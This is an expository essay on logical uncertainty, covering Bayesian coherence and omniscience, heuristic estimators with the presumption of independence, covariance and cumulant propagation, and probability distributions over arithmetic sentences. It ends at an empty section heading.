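# Heuristic arguments, logical induction and other accounts of uncertainty about mathematics

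## Why uncertainty about mathematics needs its own theory

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic or computation already fixes. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true has this kind of uncertainty, as does a programmer waiting to see what a long program will print. The program has one possible output, and the programmer lacks only the time to find out what it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses reasoners who live inside a world larger than themselves, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. For example, someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic has in a sense accepted everything that follows from them, but knows very little of it.

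Probability theory is the usual tool for handling uncertainty. On the usual account, which is Bayesian, a rational person holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revises them as evidence comes in. This works well for coins, weather and medical tests but breaks down for mathematics.

### A far digit of π

The longest calculation of π reported in Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* ran for 110 days on a single server and reached 314 trillion digits. The quadrillionth decimal digit is more than three times as far out, so that calculation did not determine whether it is a 7.

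Asked whether some far digit of π is a 7, a sensible person with no quick way to work it out would answer "probably not, about one chance in ten". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) counts this answer among the things a good reasoner should get right. The one chance in ten is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In betting terms, someone with credence 0.1 thinks 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and would buy the ticket for less or sell it for more.

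Credences also give a quantity an expected value, which is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that it is the right one. With a credence of a tenth in each of the ten digits, the expected value of the unknown digit is 4.5. No digit equals 4.5, but the same method gives a useful guess for larger quantities. For example, the expected number of 7s in the thousand places starting with that digit is 100.

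Credences are coherent when they agree with the laws of probability and with the logical relations between statements. If A implies B, then B is true in every case in which A is true, so the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. Then a long but finite calculation derives that result from the axioms of arithmetic, and there is no possible case in which 1+1=2 and the digit is something else. So "1+1=2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the second as of the first. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument about the 87,653rd digit, and it works equally well for digits further out. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the denial, and the claim gets credence 0. Coherence therefore rules out 10% and every other credence strictly between 0 and 1, and the reasoner's expected value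 for the digit is the digit itself.

We can divide our credence about an untossed coin between two possible cases, one in which it lands heads and one in which it lands tails, but only one case is possible for the digit.

Coherence requires that every logical truth get credence 1 at once. This is called logical omniscience. Writers on the problem use "logical" broadly, to cover whatever follows from the accepted axioms of mathematics as well as the truths of pure logic.

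Bets lead to the same conclusion. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), calls a set of credences coherent if no series of bets at the prices they imply would lose money in every possible state of the world. A series that would is called a Dutch book. Suppose again that the digit is a 7, and that someone who thinks 10 cents is a fair price sells the $1 ticket for 11 cents. The seller will pay out $1 in every possible state of the world, and so is certain to lose 89 cents. If the digit is not a 7, the same person would buy the ticket for 9 cents and be certain to lose the 9 cents.

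This is a strange test, though, because the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party does not. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this point about Dutch books to Ellery Eells, who made it in 1990. A person who fails the test may have reasoned well from what they had time to work out. That leaves *Embedded Agency* with the question of what makes reasoning about mathematics good, if not immunity to bad bets.

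One candidate is calibration. A reasoner is calibrated when about a fraction p of the claims it gives credence p turn out to be true. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" at each of ten thousand far places is calibrated if about a thousand of them are 7s. Calibration compares credences with results, whereas coherence compares them with one another and with logic. The person in this example may be perfectly calibrated and still be incoherent at every place. Conversely, giving 90% to a 7 at each place and spreading the other 10% over the remaining nine digits passes the simplest check of coherence, because the credences add up to 1, but it would be badly calibrated. Calibration is not enough by itself, since a reasoner who calculated some of the digits would also be calibrated and would know much more.

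### Can one treat omniscience as a harmless idealisation?

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) gave a reason to doubt that the perfectly coherent reasoner is a useful fiction like the physicist's frictionless plane. His example was also a remote digit of π. Someone who had to bet on the digit could comply fully with the theory only by computing it, even if the computation cost more than the prize, so the theory is bad advice by its own standards. Garber raised a deeper objection in 1983. He grants that philosophers had mostly accepted logical omniscience for the sake of a good theory of empirical knowledge, but argues that this assumption makes the theory of empirical knowledge fail. He uses a case that Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers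 had known about for more than half a century. On the Bayesian account, evidence e supports a theory T when the probability of T given e is higher than the probability of T alone. But Einstein already gave the anomaly probability 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing. Old evidence could therefore never support a new theory, which is absurd. Garber's explanation is that Einstein's confidence rose when he learned a logical fact, that his theory entailed the anomaly, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known.

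Garber also argues that the standard account is unfair. On that account, a person who does not know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is merely uninformed, while a person who does not know the smallest prime above one million is irrational. He finds this difference absurd, and it is hard to defend except by repeating the definition of coherence.

The demand can be met for a single digit, given enough computation, but not for arithmetic as a whole. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, whose first axiom gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If a formula in the language of arithmetic defined such a probability, it would also give a way to define arithmetical truth, because the arithmetical sentences with probability 1 would be exactly the true ones. Alfred Tarski proved that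 no formula can do that. No computer can calculate the probabilities either, since arithmetic can define every function that a computer can calculate. Mercier and colleagues show that under a weaker demand, which ties the probabilities to what the axioms can prove, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but still no program computes them.

Since full coherence may be out of reach, several philosophers have proposed relaxing it, so that the credence in B has to be at least the credence in A only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such rules don't settle what credence to hold before the proof arrives. Under the relaxed rule alone, a 60% credence that the far digit is a 7 is as acceptable as 10%, provided the other nine digits share the remaining 40%. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022), which applies Bayesian methods to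 mathematicians' arguments from analogy, states that no agreed solution exists and suggests treating omniscience as one more unresolved issue for Bayesians while the applied work goes on. That is reasonable for someone studying a few conjectures at a time, but it is not much use to someone who wants to know what credence to assign.

### Conjectures and the evidence for them

Digits of π are an easy case because everyone agrees that each possible value of an unknown digit has probability one in ten. Mathematicians also have degrees of confidence in much harder statements. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) quotes an example from Kurt Gödel, the statement that for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digit of π is not zero. Gödel thought that the probability of this statement approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. George Boolos,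 commenting on the passage, asked how one would compute such a probability.

One answer is to treat each digit as an independent draw with one chance in ten of being a zero. There are 9,899 digits strictly between the 100th and the 10,000th, so the chance that they are all zeros is one in 10 to the power of 9,899, and the stretches for larger n add next to nothing to that. Anyone who has checked the cases from 2 to 99 can then put the chance of a failure at about that figure, and further checking lowers it, as Gödel said. But the digits of π follow from a definition, and the calculation rests on a default assumption that they behave as if they were unrelated. Boolos's question then becomes when a reasoner is entitled to that assumption and what should make the reasoner give it up.

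Other evidence is harder to quantify. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Probability theory doesn't determine how much they should have raised it, because its rules require the credence to have been 0 or 1 all along.

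They named the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, as another claim with a good deal of evidence behind it and no proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude, and a day later two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified it. If the certificate holds up, the coherent credence in 2017 was exactly 1, as it was in 1859. Mathematicians whose credence was a little lower made no mistake that anyone could have pointed out at the time, so a theory of logical uncertainty has to be able to classify their credences as reasonable.

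### Three different things to want

People want different things from a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, and this causes much of the disagreement between the existing theories.

Sometimes the goal is a good estimate of one quantity, such as the number of 7s in a certain stretch of π or the share of inputs for which a program prints "yes". Success then depends on how close the estimate is to the true value for the effort spent, not on whether the estimator's other beliefs are sensible.

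A more ambitious aim is a whole body of credences that fit together and improve with time. Suppose someone estimates that a stretch of a thousand digits contains 100 sevens and that each half contains 60. Each estimate might be reasonable as a rough guess, but the halves add up to 120, so at least one has to change. Credences should also improve as new proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues collect twelve such conditions from earlier writers. For example, a computer should be able to calculate the credences, and they should approach coherence over time. A reasoner should also avoid extreme credences that have no basis in proof, and should expect its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. None of these conditions requires the credence in any particular statement to be accurate today.

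Or one may want to know why the quantity has its value. Running a program to the end settles what it prints but may not show why. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. It consists of about 17 million lines of code, which *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) describes as too much for any human to digest. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands it, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026). A credence of 1 may well be justified there, but anyone who wants an explanation still lacks one. By contrast, the rough calculation for Gödel's statement proves nothing, but a reader can follow it in a minute and see why a long enough run of zeros would be astonishing.

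Researchers have developed four kinds of theory with these aims. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value, which a further argument may overturn. A probability distribution over sentences divides credence among the complete theories that might be true, and a reasoner updates it on whatever is proved. An estimator for computations returns an expected output for a program in less time than the program takes to run. A logical inductor sets a price for every sentence on every day, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited loss.

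## How a heuristic estimator turns arguments into an estimate

A proof verifier is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof or disproof of it. It accepts the statement if the proof is valid, rejects it if the disproof is valid, and otherwise gives no verdict. Computer scientists know how to build such programs, but people also gain confidence in mathematical claims from reasoning that isn't proof. A verifier given the rough calculation for Gödel's statement about the zeros of π returns no verdict, however persuasive a reader finds the calculation.

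*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines the heuristic estimator, a counterpart to a proof verifier that always gives an answer. It is an efficient program that takes an expression Y and a set of arguments π and returns G(Y | π), its best guess of Y given those arguments. If Y is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, this guess is a probability for the statement. The estimator does not look for arguments, just as a verifier does not look for proofs. Somebody has to supply them in a formal language, and the estimate is only as sophisticated as they are.

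*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the notation, gives a small example. Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before anyone has calculated a digit, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 replaces one 4.5 with a 5 and raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. An argument that only narrowed a digit down to 5, 6, 7 or 8 would move that term from 4.5 to 6.5.

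A verifier needs only one valid proof to establish that a statement is true. Heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn them, so the estimator has to accept a set of arguments. If Alice finds a reason to think a conjecture is true and Bob finds a reason to think it is false, the estimator should return a single estimate that reflects both.

### The presumption of independence

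Most heuristic arguments have a gap that nobody can fill by calculation, and the presumption of independence is a rule for filling it. Given probabilities for A and B, and no information about how they are related, one multiplies them to estimate the probability that both are true, and revises the estimate if a relation turns up. Christiano and colleagues credit the rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in 2012, and also borrow his example of the twin primes.

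By the prime number theorem, a whole number x picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. Under the presumption of independence, the estimate is 1/ln N × 1/ln N. The estimated number of twin prime pairs up to N is therefore N/ln²N, which grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, we assign probability 1 to the conjecture that there are infinitely many.

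People then noticed relations that change the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random one. That doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and when the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 half of the time, while a random number does so two-thirds of the time. The same reasoning takes off a sixteenth for 5, a thirty-sixth for 7, and less for each larger prime. Together the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 1.32 × N/ln²N.

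The corrected estimate can still be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the simple method gives each x about a one in a hundred chance of starting a twin pair, so it predicts about one pair. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. That is high, but the estimator's probabilities allow for a count that high by chance.

These estimates do not allow for a relation that everyone has overlooked. Suppose we apply the uncorrected method to pairs x and x + 1. It again estimates N/ln²N prime pairs up to N and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The method assigned probability 1 to a false statement even though the arithmetic was correct. Someone who wants to bet on the twin prime conjecture therefore has to allow separately for undiscovered relations, because the estimator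 doesn't.

Fermat's last theorem shows how much the estimates tend to move as arguments are added. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Christiano and colleagues ask how likely a solution would look to someone who did not know this. They start by presuming that whether a number is a fourth power is unrelated to whether it is a sum of two fourth powers, which gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4. Checking the case a = 6 by hand finds no solution and lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so the cases are not separate, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers are also more common towards the lower end of each range, which raises it to 1.7%. Finally, fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

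For n = 3 the same method wrongly predicts that a solution almost certainly exists. In that case an algebraic identity turns any solution into larger ones, and a more careful analysis establishes that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the probability from 1 to 0. The paper describes such a drastic revision as unusual and contrasts it with a case where the rough method was right. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, whereas the method predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. In the smallest counterexample, d is 422,481.

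The presumption also lets us combine two arguments about the same quantity. Suppose cities are joined by one-way roads, and each road has a positive number attached. Every round trip that visits each city once has a score, the product of the numbers on its roads, and we want the total score of all such trips. A crude estimate uses the average number over all the roads. One argument refines it by averaging separately over the roads that leave each city, and another by averaging separately over the roads that enter each city. Suppose the first refinement multiplies the crude estimate by 1.5 and the second multiplies it by 1.2. If we presume that the corrections are unrelated, the combined estimate is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the crude one. Christiano and colleagues report that this method usually works well but does much worse than the crude estimate when a few roads have very large numbers. They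 traced the problem to a relation they had overlooked, and correcting for it improved the estimate.

### Six requirements

A program can meet the definition of a heuristic estimator and still be useless. Christiano and colleagues describe a deliberately bad one that takes proofs of upper and lower bounds on Y and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but the calculations that produce them are too complicated for anyone to prove anything more about them. The only provable bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. It also returns 1/2 for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

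To rule out this sort of thing, the authors list six requirements:

1. Constants: the estimate of a plain number is that number, so G(c | π) = c.
2. Linearity: G(aX + bY | π) = a × G(X | π) + b × G(Y | π), for any numbers a and b.
3. Respect for proofs: anyone who has a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument, and G(X | π) is at least 0 whenever π includes that argument.
4. Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X does not change G(X | π).
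5. Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change the estimate.
6. Independence: if π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

The midpoint estimator violates linearity. The constants and linearity properties together make the estimates behave like expected values. Respect for proofs makes arguments at least as powerful as proofs, and combined with linearity, it means that a proof that X and Y are equal can make their estimates equal.

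These rules do not make the estimator logically omniscient. The rule about constants covers the number 2 but not the expression 2 × 2, which need not get the estimate 4 until an argument carries out the multiplication. Likewise, a proof has no effect until somebody supplies it, so the estimate for the quadrillionth digit of π can stay at 4.5 even though the axioms of arithmetic already determine the digit. The estimator is also deliberately not required to get closer to the truth with every new argument, because a valid argument can mislead, especially when someone has picked it for that purpose.

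Two of the six requirements are still informal, because nobody has precisely defined an irrelevant argument or a reason to think that two quantities are related. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator that met all six.

### A circuit with three inputs

A simple way to try the idea is to estimate the probability that a Boolean circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is a fair coin flip. The circuit passes bits, each 0 or 1, through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is.

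One could run the circuit on many random inputs and average the results, but it would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². Sampling also doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does, which is the reason given for preferring deductive estimators, which reason from the definition of the quantity.

The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues apply it to a circuit whose output is the XOR of two AND gates that share an input. The circuit's input bits are z₁, z₂ and z₃. The shared input is z₁ XOR z₃, and the other inputs to the AND gates are z₁ OR z₂ and z₂ OR z₃. Each OR gate is 1 with probability 3/4 and the inner XOR gate is 1 with probability 1/2, so the estimator gives each AND gate a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of being 1. These figures are all correct. The output is 1 when exactly one AND gate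 is 1, so the estimator calculates its probability as 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

The true probability is 2/8, because only two of the eight inputs, 100 and 001, produce a 1. Both AND gates are 0 unless z₁ and z₃ differ. If they differ and z₂ is 1, both AND gates are 1 and the output is 0. If they differ and z₂ is 0, exactly one is 1 and the output is 1.

The error arises entirely at the last gate, where the estimator takes the probability that both AND gates are 1 to be 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64. The true probability is 1/4, because both gates are 1 for the inputs 110 and 011. An argument that established this would correct the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4. The same applies to much larger circuits. Suppose an argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when k apparently unrelated bits are all 1, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The estimate should then be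 about 2⁻ᵏ. If a further argument shows that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should roughly double.

### Tracking covariances and cumulants

In the circuit above, the missing information was how often two gates are 1 together. For quantities that can take any value, the corresponding information is their covariance. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where E[X] is the average value of X. It is 0 if X and Y are independent, positive if they tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance of X with itself is the variance of X, which measures how widely X is spread around its average.

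Christiano and colleagues work this out for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply real numbers, with inputs drawn independently from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Their simplest estimator passes averages from gate to gate, adding them at an addition gate and multiplying them at a multiplication gate. Adding averages is exact, but multiplying them relies on the presumption of independence. For the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have averages 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0.

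But the factors share z₂, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1 and the average of their product is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Covariance propagation gives the correct result because it carries covariances forward along with the averages.

Further into the circuit, the method has to estimate the covariance between a product XY and another quantity Z. This covariance depends on how all three vary together, which their pairwise covariances do not determine. The method assumes that X, Y and Z have a joint normal distribution, the distribution that adds the least information to the known averages and covariances. The covariance is then E[X]Cov(Y,Z) + E[Y]Cov(X,Z).

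Tracking every covariance in a circuit of n gates takes about n² steps, which may be too many. An argument is a list of pairs of gates whose covariances are worth tracking. The estimator sets all the other covariances to 0 and combines several arguments by merging their lists.

Cumulants extend the method to larger groups of quantities. The cumulant of a single quantity is its average and that of a pair is their covariance. For three quantities it is the part of E[XYZ] that is left after subtracting everything that the averages and covariances account for:

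κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X,Y)E[Z] − Cov(X,Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y,Z)E[X].

Let X and Y be the scores of two fair coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so their means and pairwise covariances are all 0. But XYZ is always 1, and the three-way cumulant is also 1. An estimator that tracks only covariances returns 0 for E[XYZ], while one that also tracks this cumulant returns 1. Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants of whichever groups the arguments list and sets all others to 0. This generalises the presumption of independence, since it assumes that a group of quantities has no joint interaction until an argument establishes one.

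### A negative estimate for a square

Setting unknown terms to 0 sounds harmless, but it can produce impossible results. Christiano and colleagues give a case with three quantities X, Y and Z, each with average 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9 and so is that of Y and Z, while nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Now estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

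1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × Cov(X,Z) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(X,Z).

Setting the unknown covariance of X and Z to 0 gives an estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square, which is impossible because a square is never negative. X and Z are each so strongly correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other, so their covariance cannot be 0.

Cumulant propagation fails the requirement to respect proofs, because it cannot take into account the one-line proof that squares are at least 0. According to the paper, it meets the other five requirements.

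The paper rejects the obvious repair of replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0, because this throws away the information that went into the −1.2 and picks a value at the very edge of what is possible. This square can average 0 only if X − 2Y + Z is always exactly 0, which would require the unknown term to cancel all the known ones. A simple version of the repair also breaks linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2 while the estimate of the whole is 0. Ignoring the covariances is no better, since they are real evidence about the answer.

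A better guess for Cov(X,Z) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, its value in the distribution that adds the least further information to the known variances and covariances. The estimate is then −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. The same approach works for longer chains. If five quantities each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the next, and we add them with alternating signs, setting the unknown covariances to 0 gives the sum a variance of −2.2, whereas the better guess gives about 1.06. A computer can find this better guess quickly.

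The same difficulty arises with higher cumulants. If a quantity X has average 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100 and third and fifth cumulants of 0, and the estimator sets the unknown sixth cumulant to 0, its estimate for the average of (100X − X³)² falls below −8,000. The better guess is unavailable here because no distribution that fits these figures adds the least information. In other cases such a distribution exists, but the authors know of no way to approximate it in a reasonable time. Tracking every covariance would avoid negative squares among pairs and leave the estimator slower but still practical. For larger groups, the only fix they know makes it exponentially slower.

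### Estimators since 2022

As of May 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimator that meets all six requirements, though there has been progress on some of them. In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still called the heuristic estimator a hypothetical algorithm, and they added another requirement, that it should not be able to predict its own errors.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, built an estimator for Boolean circuits. Its arguments are proofs of linear inequalities between the probabilities that various circuits output 1, for example a proof that one circuit outputs 1 at least as often as another. The algorithm collects these inequalities and adds the constraints that follow from how related circuits must fit together. It then finds numbers that satisfy all of them and uses these to build a simple additive model of the circuit. Neyman proves that the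 algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of its input, respects proofs, and satisfies a version of linearity in which the estimate for a circuit equals the average of the estimates with one input fixed at 0 and at 1.

The weakness is that the numbers are partly arbitrary, since many sets of numbers may satisfy the inequalities and the algorithm takes whichever it finds. Neyman considers choosing the centre of the region of possible numbers instead. If all we know about three circuits is that their probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this sensibly gives each 1/2. But if we add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, along with the inequalities that hold for any such combination, the estimate for each of the original three moves from 1/2 to 14/25, even though the new inequalities don't restrict their probabilities any further. So this variant breaks the requirement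 about irrelevant arguments.

The algorithm can also return impossible probabilities. In the simplest cases it adds up the effects of separate pieces of information. If a baseline probability is 0.10 and each of three facts about a circuit, taken alone, lowers it by 0.04, to 0.06, then adding the effects gives 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Multiplying them, in the spirit of the presumption of independence, would give 0.10 × 0.6³, or about 0.02. A proof that this circuit's probability is at least 0 would fix the estimate, because the algorithm respects every proof among its arguments, but each circuit would need its own proof.

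Neyman proves that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy his version of linearity, respect proofs and keep its estimates between 0 and 1 for all circuits. Complexity theorists generally believe that P ≠ PP, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. The theorem doesn't show that the six requirements conflict, because keeping every estimate between 0 and 1 is not one of them. But we should expect a fast estimator that meets all six to give some probabilities below 0 or above 1 until someone supplies the proof that corrects them, which is a problem if the estimates are to serve as credences.

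In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) returned to cumulant propagation and studied its accuracy on multilayer perceptrons, neural networks that alternate between multiplying their input by a matrix of weights and applying a simple non-linear function to each resulting number. The task is to estimate the average output of one network with random weights over random inputs. Their algorithm carries cumulants up to some order K through the network layer by layer. Without two adjustments, the error did not shrink as the networks got wider. The adjustments mainly handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, where the usual approximation is poor.

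With them, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the paper's best algorithm provably reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, though the proof covers only polynomial non-linear functions. In tests on networks of width 256 with a more common non-linear function, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

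This is good evidence that the default of setting unknown cumulants to 0 can be accurate in practice, but it does not repair the failure on squares. Wu and colleagues judge their method by its average error, not by the six requirements. Their guarantee is an average over randomly drawn weights, so the estimate for a particular network could still be badly wrong, or even an impossible value. Trained networks are harder still, because training gives their weights a structure that random weights lack, and Wu and colleagues leave them as an open problem.

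## Probability distributions over sentences and Bayesian updating

A heuristic estimator estimates one quantity at a time, using the arguments it is given. A more ambitious plan gives every sentence of a formal language a probability in advance, then revises these probabilities by ordinary Bayesian updating as proofs come in. In arithmetic, these sentences are the statements built from whole numbers, addition, multiplication and equality, together with "not", "and", "for every number" and "there is a number". They include 2 + 2 = 5, the twin prime conjecture, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

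Haim Gaifman began this line of work in 1964. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) extended it to a richer language that also covers functions and properties. Their definition requires that a sentence true under every interpretation of its symbols has probability 1, and that if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of φ given ψ is then P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ), provided P(ψ) > 0.

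This amounts to dividing credence among complete theories. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the total credence in the theories that contain it. Conditioning on a sentence removes the theories that lack it and scales up the credence in the rest. To include arithmetic, one keeps only the theories that contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

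### The Gaifman condition

Goldbach's conjecture is a universal statement whose instances are the claims about 4, 6, 8 and so on. A universal statement implies all its instances, so for every n, its probability is at most the probability that the first n instances are all true. The Gaifman condition requires its probability to equal the limit of these probabilities as n grows.

The condition matters for learning from examples. If C is a universal statement and I₁, I₂ and so on are its instances, then

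P(C | I₁ and … and Iₙ) = P(C) / P(I₁ and … and Iₙ).

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a minute, and C is the claim that every flash is green. Someone has credence 0.10 in C and 0.90 in the claim that each flash is an independent fair coin toss. After ten green flashes, their credence in C is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/1,024), or about 99%, and it approaches 1 with further green flashes. Now suppose they violate the Gaifman condition by moving 0.05 of the 0.90 to a third possibility, that every numbered flash is green yet C is false. Ten green flashes then raise their credence in C to only about 66%, and no number of green flashes can raise it above two-thirds.

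The axioms of arithmetic do not rule out a universal statement failing while every instance of it holds. Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The claim that it is consistent is a universal statement: for every number n, n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Each instance can be proved by decoding n and checking. The universal statement cannot be proved, so some complete, consistent theory contains all the instances together with its denial. That theory describes a number system with extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which satisfies the formula for encoding a proof of a contradiction.

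Under the Gaifman condition, all such theories have credence 0. This conflicts with non-dogmatism, which requires that only disprovable sentences have credence 0 and only provable sentences have credence 1. Hutter and colleagues note the conflict and adopt a weaker rule, which requires positive probability only for sentences that are true under some interpretation in which, roughly, the language has a name for every object that matters. They prove that a reasoner can approach certainty in every universal statement of this kind by checking its instances if and only if the reasoner's probabilities satisfy both the Gaifman condition and the weaker rule.

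### Two ways to build a distribution

Hutter and colleagues also prove that probabilities with both properties exist. They list every sentence that is true under some interpretation of the required kind and choose one such interpretation for each. The i-th interpretation gets a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true, so every sentence on the list has a positive probability. The proof gives no method for writing down the list or for finding out what is true in each interpretation.

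Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that a random process produces a theory containing it. The process draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely than long ones, and accepts each only if it is consistent with those already accepted. Repeated without end, this produces a complete theory.

For example, let C be a conjecture and D the claim that 100 is a counterexample to it. Suppose that each draw picks C with probability 0.2 and each of D, not-C and not-D with probability 0.1, and that the remaining draws have no bearing on these four sentences. If C comes up first, the procedure can no longer accept D or not-C. If not-C comes up first, D and not-D remain equally likely. Over all the orders, C has a probability of 53% and not-D has a probability of 70%. Conditioning on not-D raises the probability of C to 0.53/0.70,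 or about 76%, so ruling out 100 as a counterexample supports the conjecture, as it should.

But a short calculation determines whether 100 is a counterexample. If it is not, and the procedure starts from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, D contradicts those axioms and no run can include it. Not-D then has probability 1 and C has probability 2/3 before anyone checks 100, so checking it changes neither. Checking also changes nothing for any other distribution that gives credence 1 to all theorems. Conditioning on instances works for the lamp because its flashes do not follow from any axioms. In arithmetic, the instances that people check are theorems, so a coherent reasoner already gives them probability 1.

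No program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, so a program that approximates Demski's procedure has to search for contradictions for a limited time and correct its estimates later. In the example, it would put C at 53% until it found the refutation of D and at 67% afterwards, so checking an instance does raise the estimate. But if C is true and has no proof, its negation is consistent with the axioms, and some runs will draw the negation early and accept it. The estimates then converge to a number below 1, no matter how many instances the program checks.

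### Why no program can compute these probabilities

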